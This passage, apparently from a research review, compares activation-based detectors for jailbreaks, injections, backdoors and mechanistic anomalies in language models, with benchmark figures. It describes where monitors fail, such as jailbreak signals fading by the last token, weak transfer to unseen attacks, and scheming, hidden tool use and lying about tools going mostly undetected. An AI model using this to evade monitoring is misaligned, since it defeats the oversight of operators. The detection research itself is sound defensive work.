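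*LLM Forensics* (2026) supports this account. It also studies triggers that switch the output language, in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and finds separate internal features that detect the trigger, carry its effect forward and track the language being written. Some features responded reliably to the trigger, but removing them rarely stopped the switch. An early signal at one token and a late signal at another can therefore belong to the same backdoor.

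An operator can't identify the kind of attack from the depth of an anomaly, because an anomaly in the last layers could come from a backdoor or from an instruction in a programming question. The variation in depth is still a good reason to monitor all the layers. Monitoring them all may also help against an attacker who trains a backdoor to evade detection, though LCF resisted such training only to a limited extent.

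### Displacement and dispersion

LCF could barely predict whether a model would get a question wrong. Min and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions based on common misconceptions, and calibrated it on other questions from the same set. The three models chose the right answer 29–40% of the time. The AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones was 0.57 in Llama, 0.58 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.48 in Gemma-2, and no single layer exceeded 0.62.

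Min and colleagues explain the failure by distinguishing displacement from dispersion. Here "displacement" has a second meaning, a shift of the whole layer profile away from the ordinary average. "Dispersion" means that the scores are unusually spread out across the layers, whatever their average. For example, standardised scores of 2, 2, 2 and 2 are displaced, while scores of 2, −2, 2 and −2 are dispersed. They argue that an attack shifts the profile, whereas a gap in the model's knowledge spreads the scores out, and that $D$ detects only the shift.

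But $D$ responds to both. If the four layers vary independently, both profiles have a $D$ of 4. If the layers normally rise and fall together, the dispersed profile scores higher, as did the input that broke the usual relationship in the two-layer example. Strong dispersion should therefore have raised $D$ for the wrong answers, so the more likely explanation is that the difference was too small.

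Their measurements of dispersion support this. In Llama, the average spread across layers was 0.75 for questions answered wrongly and 0.67 for those answered correctly, a small but statistically significant difference. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 0.72 and 0.68, a difference that could be due to chance, and in Gemma-2 they were nearly equal. Min and colleagues also report a larger effect in Llama, with variance 1.73 times as high for wrong answers. But that figure covers only the 8 of 32 layers where the difference was statistically significant, and it compares variance across many questions at a given layer, which a detector can't calculate for a single prompt.

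Two of the models made more errors on questions with high $D$ scores. Llama answered 36% of questions correctly in the quarter with the lowest scores and 21% in the quarter with the highest, and Qwen2.5-7B answered 48% and 30% correctly. But Gemma-2 was most accurate in the quarter with the highest scores, at 43%, so a more unusual layer profile wasn't a consistent sign of a wrong answer.

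## Does layer-to-layer change beat other ways of reading activations?

LCF missed many plain harmful requests that LLMScan caught. Unlike LCF, LLMScan learned from labelled attacks and measured something other than displacement, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. A fairer test would use the same labels and prompts and vary only what the detector measures. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, ran a test of this kind on harmful prompts.

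### Position, change and shape

Sim and Park used nine open models of 1.2 to 70 billion parameters and seven benchmarks of safe and unsafe prompts, among them WildJailbreak and XSTest. Their probe, Geometry-Lite, starts from the hidden state of the prompt's last token after every layer. It turns each hidden state into a margin, a number that is positive on the safe side of a boundary and negative on the unsafe side. They define the margin in three ways:

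- The centroid margin compares the hidden state's distances to the average unsafe prompt and the average safe one.
- The neighbour margin does the same with the eight nearest unsafe and the eight nearest safe training prompts.
- The linear margin is the score of a linear probe trained at that layer to separate the two groups.

The centroid margin, for example, is

$$m_\ell=\lVert h_\ell-\mu_\ell^{\text{unsafe}}\rVert-\lVert h_\ell-\mu_\ell^{\text{safe}}\rVert$$

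where $\mu_\ell$ is a group's average hidden state at layer $\ell$. A prompt 5 units from the unsafe average and 3 from the safe one has a margin of 2.

Each definition gives a layer profile, which Geometry-Lite reduces to 13 numbers. Seven describe position, such as the final margin, the lowest margin and the share of layers on the unsafe side. Two describe change by adding up the steps towards the unsafe side, one over the whole model and one over its last third. Four describe shape, such as the layer where the profile first crosses the boundary and how directly it reaches its endpoint. A logistic regression classifies the prompt from all 39 numbers.

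Suppose one prompt has margins of 1, 0.5, −1, −2 and −1.5 in a five-layer model. It ends at −1.5, spends three of the five layers on the unsafe side, and moves 3 units towards that side along the way. Another prompt has a margin of −1.5 at every layer. It ends in the same place and is on the unsafe side throughout, but a detector that measured only change would miss it because its margin never moves.

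### How the methods compare

Sim and Park trained four other kinds of probe on the same prompts. The single-layer probe uses whichever layer did best in validation. Stacked linear probes score the prompt at every layer, and a logistic regression combines the scores. Stacked average directions work the same way, but each layer's score is a projection onto the line between the average safe and average unsafe activations. The displacement model receives only the differences in activations between neighbouring layers.

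| Method | AUROC | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | True-positive rate at 5% false positives | AUROC on an unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.941 | 34.1% | 68.7% | 0.842 |
| Stacked average directions | 0.911 | 28.0% | 57.4% | 0.889 |
| Displacement model | 0.945 | 35.8% | 69.4% | 0.897 |
| Stacked linear probes | 0.954 | 38.5% | 74.7% | 0.889 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 40.9% | 75.0% | 0.898 |

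Using all the layers helps only a little on average, but the benefit is clearer at a strict threshold. At a 5% false positive rate, Geometry-Lite caught about 6 percentage points more unsafe prompts than the best single layer. Stacked linear probes did nearly as well without any summary of the profile's change or shape.

Even this benefit disappears on difficult prompts at the strictest threshold. Sim and Park chose in advance BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and ToxicChat, which contains real users' messages, as the hard benchmarks. With 1% false positives, each of the five methods caught between 18.7% and 20.6% of the unsafe prompts in these benchmarks.

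The displacement model adapts a method that Damirchi and colleagues proposed in *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026). The original method follows every token through all the layers and passes the displacements to an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time. Damirchi and colleagues trained it on a single dataset and found that it outperformed linear probes on other tasks. Sim and Park gave their version only the last token, so that every method had the same information, and they used the same training settings for all nine models. The score of 0.945 therefore doesn't show how well the original method would perform.

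The displacement model doesn't isolate change either, because the displacements add up to a position:

$$h_L=h_1+\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\delta_\ell$$

Here $h_1$ and $h_L$ are the hidden states after the first and last layers, and $\delta_\ell$ is the displacement between layers $\ell$ and $\ell+1$. An LSTM can learn to sum the displacements, which gives $h_L - h_1$, so its good score may depend heavily on the final hidden state's position.

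### Position carries most of the signal

The clearest evidence comes from removing parts of Geometry-Lite. These are the AUROCs for different subsets of the 39 numbers:

| Numbers kept | All benchmarks | Hard benchmarks | Unseen benchmark | Unseen hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 0.954 | 0.881 | 0.898 | 0.821 |
| Change only | 0.900 | 0.823 | 0.795 | 0.781 |
| Shape only | 0.851 | 0.767 | 0.776 | 0.690 |
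| Position and change | 0.955 | 0.883 | 0.898 | 0.823 |
| All 39 | 0.955 | 0.883 | 0.898 | 0.821 |

Once the probe has the position numbers, the others add almost nothing. Change reaches 0.900 by itself, but total movement partly measures position, because a profile that ends deep on the unsafe side has usually moved there from somewhere else. The position numbers also include some change, because Sim and Park count the net change from the first layer to the last as a position number.

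Predictions using only the position numbers were correct in 88.4% of 23,481 cases. Adding the change and shape numbers raised this to 88.6%, correcting 108 mistakes and introducing 62 new ones. At one strict threshold, which allowed 5% false positives, the change numbers slightly raised the true-positive rate on unseen hard benchmarks, from 29.8% to 30.4%.

Sim and Park also measured how far apart safe and unsafe prompts were in the last third of the layers, relative to the variation within each group. The gap was 2.18 for the linear margin and 0.10 for the steps between neighbouring layers, which is less than 5% as large. On unseen hard benchmarks, this ratio rose to 11.7%, mostly because the gap for the linear margin shrank.

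The design of this last comparison favours position. Sim and Park trained a probe at each layer to separate the two groups by position, but they didn't train one to separate them by displacement. They measure change as the difference between the scores of two separately trained probes. A hidden state can move a long way parallel to both boundaries without affecting that difference, and the difference can shift just because the two probes use different scales. The experiment shows that changes in the safety margin add little, but it is weaker evidence about displacement in all 4,096 dimensions, which is what Min and colleagues measure.

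Mohammad and Bayazıt concluded the opposite, that the shape of the profile is more informative than any single layer. Their figures fit Sim and Park's conclusion better, since the last layer's value alone did nearly as well as the whole profile. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) also reports good results from probes that use only the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with F1 scores of 99% on WildJailbreak, 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on AEGIS 2.0. Those scores vary much more between benchmarks than scores vary between methods in most of these comparisons.

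### What happens on an unfamiliar benchmark?

Sim and Park measured how well each method transfers by training it on six of the benchmarks and testing it on the seventh. The best single layer's score fell the most, from 0.941 to 0.842. Stacked average directions, the weakest method on benchmarks it was trained on, did about as well as the stacked linear probes on the new one.

The kind of boundary explains much of this. A linear probe is fitted to whatever best separates its training examples, including quirks of the particular benchmarks. Its gap between safe and unsafe prompts fell from 2.80 on the training benchmarks to 0.85 on an unseen hard one. The centroid margin's gap was much smaller on the training benchmarks, at 1.05, but fell only to 0.96.

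On unseen hard benchmarks, a version of Geometry-Lite that used only the centroid margin had an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.821 for the full version. With 5% false positives, it caught 37.5% of unsafe prompts, while the full version caught 29.1%. An operator who expects unfamiliar prompts would gain more from a simpler boundary than from adding measures of change.

The displacement LSTM held up well in these tests. Its average of 0.897 was about the same as Geometry-Lite's and slightly higher than that of the stacked linear probes. The ranking of the methods depends on which benchmark was held out of training. On WildJailbreak, the LSTM reached 0.984, compared with 0.835 for the best single layer, but on ToxicChat it reached 0.818, compared with 0.877 for the stacked average directions.

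### Choosing layers that fail in different ways

Layers can complement each other even if the steps between them aren't informative. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, describes a detector called Sentinel that exploits this:

1. Train a small probe at each layer and discard the layers that separate harmful from harmless prompts poorly.
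2. Reword harmful prompts in many ways, for example by declaring the request fictional, and record how each layer's probe responds.
3. Start with the best layer. Add another only if its pattern of responses differs enough from those of the layers already chosen.
4. Join the hidden states from the chosen layers and train one classifier on them.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the procedure chose layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20.

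No single layer worked for detecting harmful requests under every rewording. In Qwen3-4B, detection from early layers was reliable when a fictional framing came before the request, but detection from the last few layers mostly failed. In Llama-3.1-8B, text added before the request made detection worse in the deeper layers, and text added after it made detection worse in the middle layers. Such rewordings reduced the models' own refusals by 41%, while the performance of middle-layer probes fell by only 6%.

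Sentinel averaged 90.5–93.7% accuracy on four benchmarks across six models. In a further test, it caught 91% of 5,000 jailbreak prompts, while three other detectors that use a model's internal values caught 67–72%. That test contained only attacks, so it did not measure false alarms.

The training data may limit how far these results generalize. It consisted of 1,000 sexually explicit descriptions as harmful examples and 1,000 descriptions of scenes at home as harmless ones, so it included no ordinary questions. Three of the four main benchmarks also consist largely of explicit prompts. On the fourth, which mixes tweets with several kinds of harmful request, Sentinel's AUROC was only 0.60–0.78, compared with 0.84 for a classifier that checks the prompt's text for explicit content. The main results also don't compare Sentinel with its own best single layer, so it's hard to tell how much of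 its accuracy comes from combining layers.

### Jailbreaks that the last token hides

All these probes look at the end of the prompt. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) examined what they can miss there. Doda used three models and a probe from SafeSwitch, which activates a refusal mechanism if its probe detects harm at the last token. Doda trained the probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on new harmful requests, both alone and inside jailbreak templates.

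The probes caught about 95% of the plain requests. When the same requests were placed inside a jailbreak, the detection rate fell to 72% in Llama-3.1-8B, 87% in Mistral-7B and 64% in OLMo3-7B. Larger probes didn't reliably help. With a hidden layer 16 times as wide, detection rose to 78% in Llama but fell to 56% in OLMo3.

Doda then applied the same probes to earlier tokens. In all 279 missed jailbreaks where software could locate the original request within the prompt, the probe detected harm there. This suggests that the signal was present but had faded by the last token, although the evidence is weakened by the fact that every harmless XSTest prompt also contained at least one token that set off the probe. Raising an alarm at any suspicious token would therefore flag all the jailbreaks and all the harmless prompts.

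What worked better was to model the whole sequence of tokens. Doda compressed each hidden state to 64 numbers and fitted two hidden Markov models, one to harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as the product of a process that switches between a few unobserved states, each with its own typical values. The score compares how well the two models explain a prompt of $T$ tokens:

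$$s=\frac{1}{T}\Big[\log p_{\text{harmful}}(z_{1:T})-\log p_{\text{harmless}}(z_{1:T})\Big]$$

Here $z_{1:T}$ is the sequence of compressed hidden states. Doda set the threshold without using any jailbreaks or XSTest prompts. These are the shares each method flagged:

| Prompts and method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, last-token probe | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
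| Jailbreaks, token sequence | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Harmless XSTest, last-token probe | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Harmless XSTest, token sequence | 9.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |

The token sequence was better on both counts, and it caught 90–95% of the jailbreaks that the last-token probe had missed. But like the entropy trend, it runs across tokens rather than layers, so it isn't evidence for layerwise instability. It may not depend on change between tokens either. Each state of a hidden Markov model has its own typical position in activation space, so much of the score could come from where the tokens' activations lie, regardless of their order. Shuffling those activations would test this.

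Jailbreak templates are also much longer than XSTest questions. Doda proposes testing jailbreaks of controlled length in future work and presents the sequence model as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector. Testing harmless requests in the same templates would be just as useful, since the model might be responding to the template rather than the harmful request.

### Why the result may differ without labels

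Every method so far uses examples of harmful prompts to set the boundary between safe and unsafe hidden states. A detector that learns only from ordinary prompts cannot learn this boundary, so it can measure how far a hidden state is from the ordinary range, but not whether it lies on the unsafe side. The relative performance of position and layer-to-layer change might therefore be different for such a detector.

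As an invented example, suppose the subject of a prompt shifts the hidden state in some direction, and the shift persists as later layers add to it. Across ordinary prompts, the hidden state's position in that direction has a standard deviation of 10 units. Each layer's displacement in that direction is normally 1 unit, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If an injection makes one layer add 4 units instead, the hidden state ends up 3 units from where it would have been. That is 0.3 standard deviations in position but 6 in displacement, because subtracting the previous layer's hidden state cancels most of the variation due to the subject.

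A probe trained with labels can avoid this problem by finding a direction that the subject hardly affects. It may then gain nothing from displacement, as in Sim and Park's results, while a detector trained without labels gains a lot. Displacement can also miss an input that is unusual from the first layer if every later layer processes it normally, because only its position is then unusual.

Position works reasonably well without labels. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, fitted several detectors to safe prompts only, using hidden states from a single layer:

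| Model | Mahalanobis distance | Sparse-concept distance | Linear probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.892 | 0.914 | 0.993 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.913 | 0.937 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 | 0.915 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.843 | 0.900 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 | 0.856 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756 | 0.762 | 0.982 |

Compared with Mahalanobis distance, labels raise the AUROC by 0.06 to 0.15 in the five larger models and by 0.23 in the smallest.

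The middle column shows one of the researchers' own methods, which groups similar safe prompts by the concepts that a sparse autoencoder finds in their hidden states. For a new prompt, it measures the distance to the centre of the nearest group, counting only the concepts that are most often active on safe prompts. Chen and colleagues reason that similar prompts tend to activate the same few concepts, so the detector can ignore most of the others. The method beat Mahalanobis distance in five of the six models, though barely in two of them.

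LCF, which uses displacement at all layers, had an AUROC of 0.65 for plain harmful requests in Llama 3 8B, well below the 0.913 that Mahalanobis distance reached at one layer. The prompts and calibration sets were different, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Still, the Mahalanobis result shows that hidden states can be useful without labels, so the case for displacement can't assume otherwise. A proper comparison, which none of these experiments makes, would calibrate one detector on hidden states and another on displacements from the same ordinary prompts, then test both on the same attacks.

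### Detecting an answer given for the wrong reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the researcher Paul Christiano set out in 2022, also learns from trusted examples. It is meant instead to detect when a model produces an answer by a different internal process from the one it uses on those examples, even if the answer looks normal. For instance, a model might approve most invoices because the figures add up, but approve one because of a phrase in its footer.

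To test the idea, researchers need models that sometimes use the wrong process, and they need to know when this happens. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built such models by fine-tuning. A quirky model answers correctly if the name Alice appears in the prompt and follows a faulty rule if the name is Bob. Under the faulty rule for addition, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so for 31 + 24 it rejects 55 and accepts 65. Under the one for sentiment, it calls a review positive if the review contains a word from a list of positive words. The team fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 tasks, which produced 96 quirky models.

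Their detector never sees an example with Bob:

1. Take the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt.
2. Train a probe at every layer to predict the answer from the hidden state.
3. For each example, join the outputs of all the probes into one vector.
4. Fit a Gaussian to these vectors.
5. Score a new example by its Mahalanobis distance from the average.

Each detector had to separate the hardest quarter of the questions with Bob from the hardest quarter of those with Alice. Both groups differ from the easy questions used for calibration, so a detector that only measured difficulty would fail.

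The average AUROC ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 across seven kinds of probe. Detection was nearly perfect on most arithmetic tasks and good on review sentiment and on whether one sentence implies another. It was weaker on capital cities (0.69–0.90), science questions (0.72–0.83) and who wrote a book (0.72–0.88). According to Mallen and colleagues, the models had not learned to behave very differently for Bob on those three tasks. Five of the seven kinds of probe need the correct answers to the easy questions, but the method needs no examples of bad behaviour.

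With this detector, the distinction between position and change partly disappears. The probe outputs at three layers, $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$, can be converted into $m_1$, $m_2-m_1$ and $m_3-m_2$, and back again. Mahalanobis distance is the same for both lists if the detector uses the full covariance matrix without shrinkage. An example can therefore get a high score because it moves abnormally between layers, even if its value at every layer is ordinary. But the result can't show whether examples in the quirky models were detected this way or from their positions alone.

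### A broader test of the quirky models

A detector could also do well in the 2023 experiment by noticing that a name was new, because every normal example contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) instead used 16 names that call for correct answers and 16 that call for the faulty rule. The detector learned from four names in the first group and was tested on other names from both groups, so a new name no longer identified an anomaly.

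In Mistral 7B, the additional names improved detection by Mahalanobis distance only on modular addition and made it much worse on many other tasks. The high scores from 2023 are therefore partly due to the names.

Johnston and colleagues then compared many kinds of evidence. Besides hidden states, they estimated how much each attention head contributes to the choice between "yes" and "no", and how much interfering with the model would damage a trained probe. For each, they used either Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor. These are the average AUROCs over all tasks for detectors that saw no test examples in advance:

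| What the detector measures | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Hidden states, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Effect of attention heads on the answer, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Effect of attention heads on the answer, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Effect of interference on a probe, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
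| Effect of interference on a probe, Mahalanobis distance | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Active concepts never seen in trusted examples | – | 0.737 |
| Probe trained on common misconceptions | 0.642 | – |
| Change in the answer after rephrasing | 0.506 | – |

The best methods score close to each other in each model. Detectors that also had access to a mixed, unlabelled set of test examples could do better, and one averaged 0.936 in Mistral and 0.791 in Llama. An operator who can collect suspicious traffic before deciding what to flag might be able to use such a method, but it wouldn't help catch the first attack.

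The averages conceal large differences between tasks. Here the first number is the average over detectors and the second is the best result of any detector:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 / 1.000 | 0.932 / 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 / 1.000 | 0.921 / 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 / 0.987 | 0.494 / 0.581 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 / 0.952 | 0.524 / 0.583 |
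| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 / 0.957 | 0.529 / 0.558 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.488 / 0.760 | 0.528 / 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 / 0.642 | 0.415 / 0.572 |

Anomalies in the arithmetic tasks were easy to detect in both models, including for the three operations left out of the table. On the other tasks, the average detector was close to guessing in Llama. Llama didn't learn to answer differently for Bob on the hemisphere, implication and science questions, so there was no anomaly to find. In the science task, over 99% of the trusted answers were "true" and over 99% of the test answers were "false", an extreme shift for any detector. Llama did learn the faulty rules for populations and sentiment, but detection was poor there too. The answers were similarly imbalanced in the population task but not in the sentiment task.

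Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks. They also note that detection was harder in Llama, the more capable of the two models, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

Two results suggest that the detectors mainly respond to a Bob-like context, and perhaps not to the faulty reasoning at all. First, Bob's rule gives the same answer as Alice's on many questions, and for hidden states in Mistral with the local outlier factor, the AUROC was 0.841 on those questions and 0.807 where the two disagree. Second, detection worked well on modular addition in Mistral, although the model had hardly learned to behave differently for Bob. If so, an operator would get alarms on many correct answers.

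Changing the formula doesn't seem to help much. Across tasks and layers, Mahalanobis distance on hidden states correlated at 0.97 with the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with the count of new concepts. When one of these measures fails on a task, the others usually fail too. The correlation with the attention-head measure was only 0.60. That measure did worse overall but sometimes beat guessing where hidden states didn't. Simply combining the two didn't improve results.

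Combining layers helped more. For the hemisphere questions in Mistral, the local outlier factor on hidden states averaged 0.732 at single layers, and the combined score was 0.846. Johnston and colleagues did not test displacement. The closest thing they tested was the output of each layer's feed-forward network, which is part of the displacement, but their main results use hidden states. Displacement is calculated from hidden states, so it could easily share their weaknesses.

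*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures how well trusted examples account for the model's behaviour on a new input, without using hidden states. It uses influence functions, which estimate how an output depends on particular examples through the model's weights. If the input is normal, weight changes that alter the output should also alter the model's behaviour on trusted examples, whereas the output on an anomalous input depends more on weight changes that leave normal behaviour intact. The method reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on several kinds of backdoor in language models. It was tested mainly on backdoors, so it's less clear how well it would detect jailbreaks or injections.

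### The methods side by side

Measuring how activations change between layers adds little to measuring their position when a detector has labelled attacks. Whether it helps detectors without labelled attacks is an open question. The table lists the main options, including LCF for comparison.

| Method | Labels needed | Layers read | What is scored | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer probe | Safe and unsafe prompts | One | Position relative to a boundary | Loses the most accuracy on an unseen benchmark |
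| Stacked linear probes | Safe and unsafe prompts | All | Position at every layer | Boundaries fit the training benchmarks too closely |
| Geometry-Lite | Safe and unsafe prompts | All | Position, change and shape of the margins | Change and shape add almost nothing |
| Displacement model (last token) | Safe and unsafe prompts | All | Sequence of displacements | Can recover position, so doesn't isolate change |
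| Sentinel | Harmful and harmless prompts | A few chosen layers | Joined hidden states | Narrow training data, weak on a mixed benchmark |
| Token-sequence model | Plain harmful and harmless prompts | One | Hidden states from token to token | May respond to length or to the jailbreak template |
| Single-layer Mahalanobis distance | Ordinary prompts only | One | Distance from the ordinary average | Clearly behind a probe with labels |
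| LCF | Ordinary prompts only | All | Size of unusual displacements | Misses many plain harmful requests in smaller models |
| Quirky-model detector, 2023 | Usually correct answers to easy questions | All | Joined probe outputs | Could succeed by noticing a new name |
| Hidden-state outlier detectors, 2025 | Trusted examples only | One or all | Distance or local density | Close to guessing on several tasks |
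| Functional attribution | Trusted examples only | None | Dependence on trusted examples | Evidence mostly from backdoors |

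## How many false alarms would such a detector raise?

AUROC compares one bad input with one ordinary input at a time, so it doesn't reflect how rare bad inputs are. Real traffic is almost entirely ordinary inputs, so even a small false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

Suppose an operator receives 100,000 prompts, of which 1 in 1,000 is malicious, and the detector catches 95 of the 100 malicious ones. The number of false alarms depends on the other 99,900:

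| False-positive rate | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 14,985 | 95 | 0.6% |
| 10% | 9,990 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 999 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 95 | 49% |

The general formula is

$$\text{share correct}=\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+(1-\pi)F}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of prompts that are malicious, $T$ the true-positive rate and $F$ the false-positive rate. With ten times as many attacks, the share in the first row would rise to 6%.

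The first row is realistic for LCF, whose false-positive rate was about 12–22%. At 15%, an alarm raises the chance that a prompt is malicious from 0.1% to 0.6%. An alarm can therefore help an operator decide which prompts to check further, but it is a poor reason to refuse one.

The table makes strict thresholds look better than they are because it assumes 95% detection throughout. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin tested a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on datasets left out of its training. It caught 56% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 3%, but only 20% at 0.4%. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, the stricter threshold would raise the share of correct alarms from 1.8% to 4.9%, but the probe would miss four out of five jailbreaks.

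### Repeated checks and small calibration sets

False alarms accumulate when a detector checks an agent at every step of a task. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that if each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% over five checks, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. But checks on the same task tend to give similar results, so the true chance over ten checks could be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

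Gao also tested monitors on an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B whose tools returned text containing an injected instruction. The monitors had to predict whether the agent would follow it, and the agent attempted each case ten times. Although one probe had an AUROC of 0.92 over single attempts, at a threshold calibrated for 5% false alarms it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction at least once. Two other monitors, calibrated for 10%, raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of new cases. The test covers one agent and one kind of attack, so these rates may not hold for others.

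Small calibration sets add to the uncertainty. The most cautious choice of threshold is the highest score among $m$ ordinary examples. That threshold is too low only if none of the examples falls in the top $\alpha$ of all ordinary scores, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is at most $\alpha$, an operator needs

$$(1-\alpha)^m\leq 0.05$$

Guaranteeing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 5% requires at least 59 independent calibration examples. A limit of 1% requires 299, and 0.1% requires 2,995. The 200 examples that Min and colleagues used for LCF are too few to guarantee 1%. Even a 10% guarantee would allow only 12 of the 200 scores above the threshold, and they allowed 20. The guarantee also assumes that new traffic resembles the calibration set, which a larger sample of old traffic can't ensure.

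### Unfamiliar inputs and unforeseen failures

A detector of unusual inputs can flag harmless inputs because they use a rare language, cover a new subject or have an odd format. It can also miss harmful inputs that look ordinary. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) measures both problems with MOOD, a benchmark that tests whether monitors catch failures their designers did not foresee.

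Developers have trained existing guard models on so much safety data that it's hard to find a failure new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure, then tested them on those seven. Most of these failures are things the assistant does, such as lying about a tool, and only some involve a manipulated prompt.

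They then added two measures of unfamiliarity to the guard model's score. One is the Mahalanobis distance of the last token's hidden state at the final layer. The other is perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts the text badly. They gave these measures as much weight as they could without reducing detection of familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. The table shows the share of failures caught with Gemma 2 9B, at a false-positive rate of 1% on familiar, safe conversations:

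| Failure | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance | With both measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
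| Average | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The improvement is useful, especially for jailbreaks. Among the Qwen2.5 models, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard with both measures caught 29.9% of these failures on average, slightly more than the 28.5% caught by a 32-billion-parameter guard without them. But the benefit depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. Adding Mahalanobis distance to the Gemma 2 9B guard raised average detection by about 12 percentage points at a false-positive rate of 2%, but by only about 1 point at 0.5%. These averages also include familiar kinds of unsafe conversation.

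The bottom three kinds of failure mostly went undetected. In one example, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant, which has only a mortgage calculator, runs the calculator. Perplexity averages over every word in the conversation, and so few of them are surprising that the anomaly barely changes the average. Feng and colleagues also suggest that a model's hidden states may lose distinctions that didn't matter in its training data.

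In one test on safe conversations translated into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% when combined with perplexity and 98.4% when combined with Mahalanobis distance. If 2% of an operator's traffic were in Swahili, using Mahalanobis distance would raise the overall false-positive rate from 1% to about 3%.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the calibration data reduced the false-alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average detection of unsafe conversations stayed the same. The fix needs few examples, but somebody first has to notice the problem and confirm that the conversations are harmless. The next language or document format may need the same treatment. MOOD didn't test layer profiles, but a detector that learns its normal profile from ordinary inputs has the same problem, and LCF needed separate calibration for emails and programming questions.

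### Do detectors transfer to new attacks?

Labelled attacks don't remove the problem, because a new attack may differ from those in the training data. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts, using 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests. They trained probes on the last prompt token to predict whether an attempt would succeed. For familiar attack methods, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in three models and at least 70% in the other two. Kirch and colleagues then took the most successful methods and left each one out of training in turn. These are the average accuracies on the method left out, with a range covering three kinds of probe:

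| Model | Accuracy on an unseen attack method |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 41–51% |
| Gemma-7B | 47–61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55–62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55–64% |
| Ministral-8B | 74–79% |

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a model. But their probes predict whether a jailbreak will succeed, which is harder than recognising an attempt. A detector meant to flag every attempt might transfer better across types of jailbreak.

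Fomin tested recognition on 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total. In ordinary cross-validation, the training and test prompts come from the same datasets. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the probe is trained without any prompts from the dataset used to test it.

| Model | AUROC, same datasets | AUROC, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
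| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Many of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe can do well by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from Llama's hidden states 89% of the time. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including removing the directions that best identify the datasets, and none closed the gap.

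Part of the drop may come from how Fomin calculated the score for unseen datasets. It pools the outputs of separately trained probes, which may use different scales. Different scales can't affect the AUROC within individual unseen datasets, but that still ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

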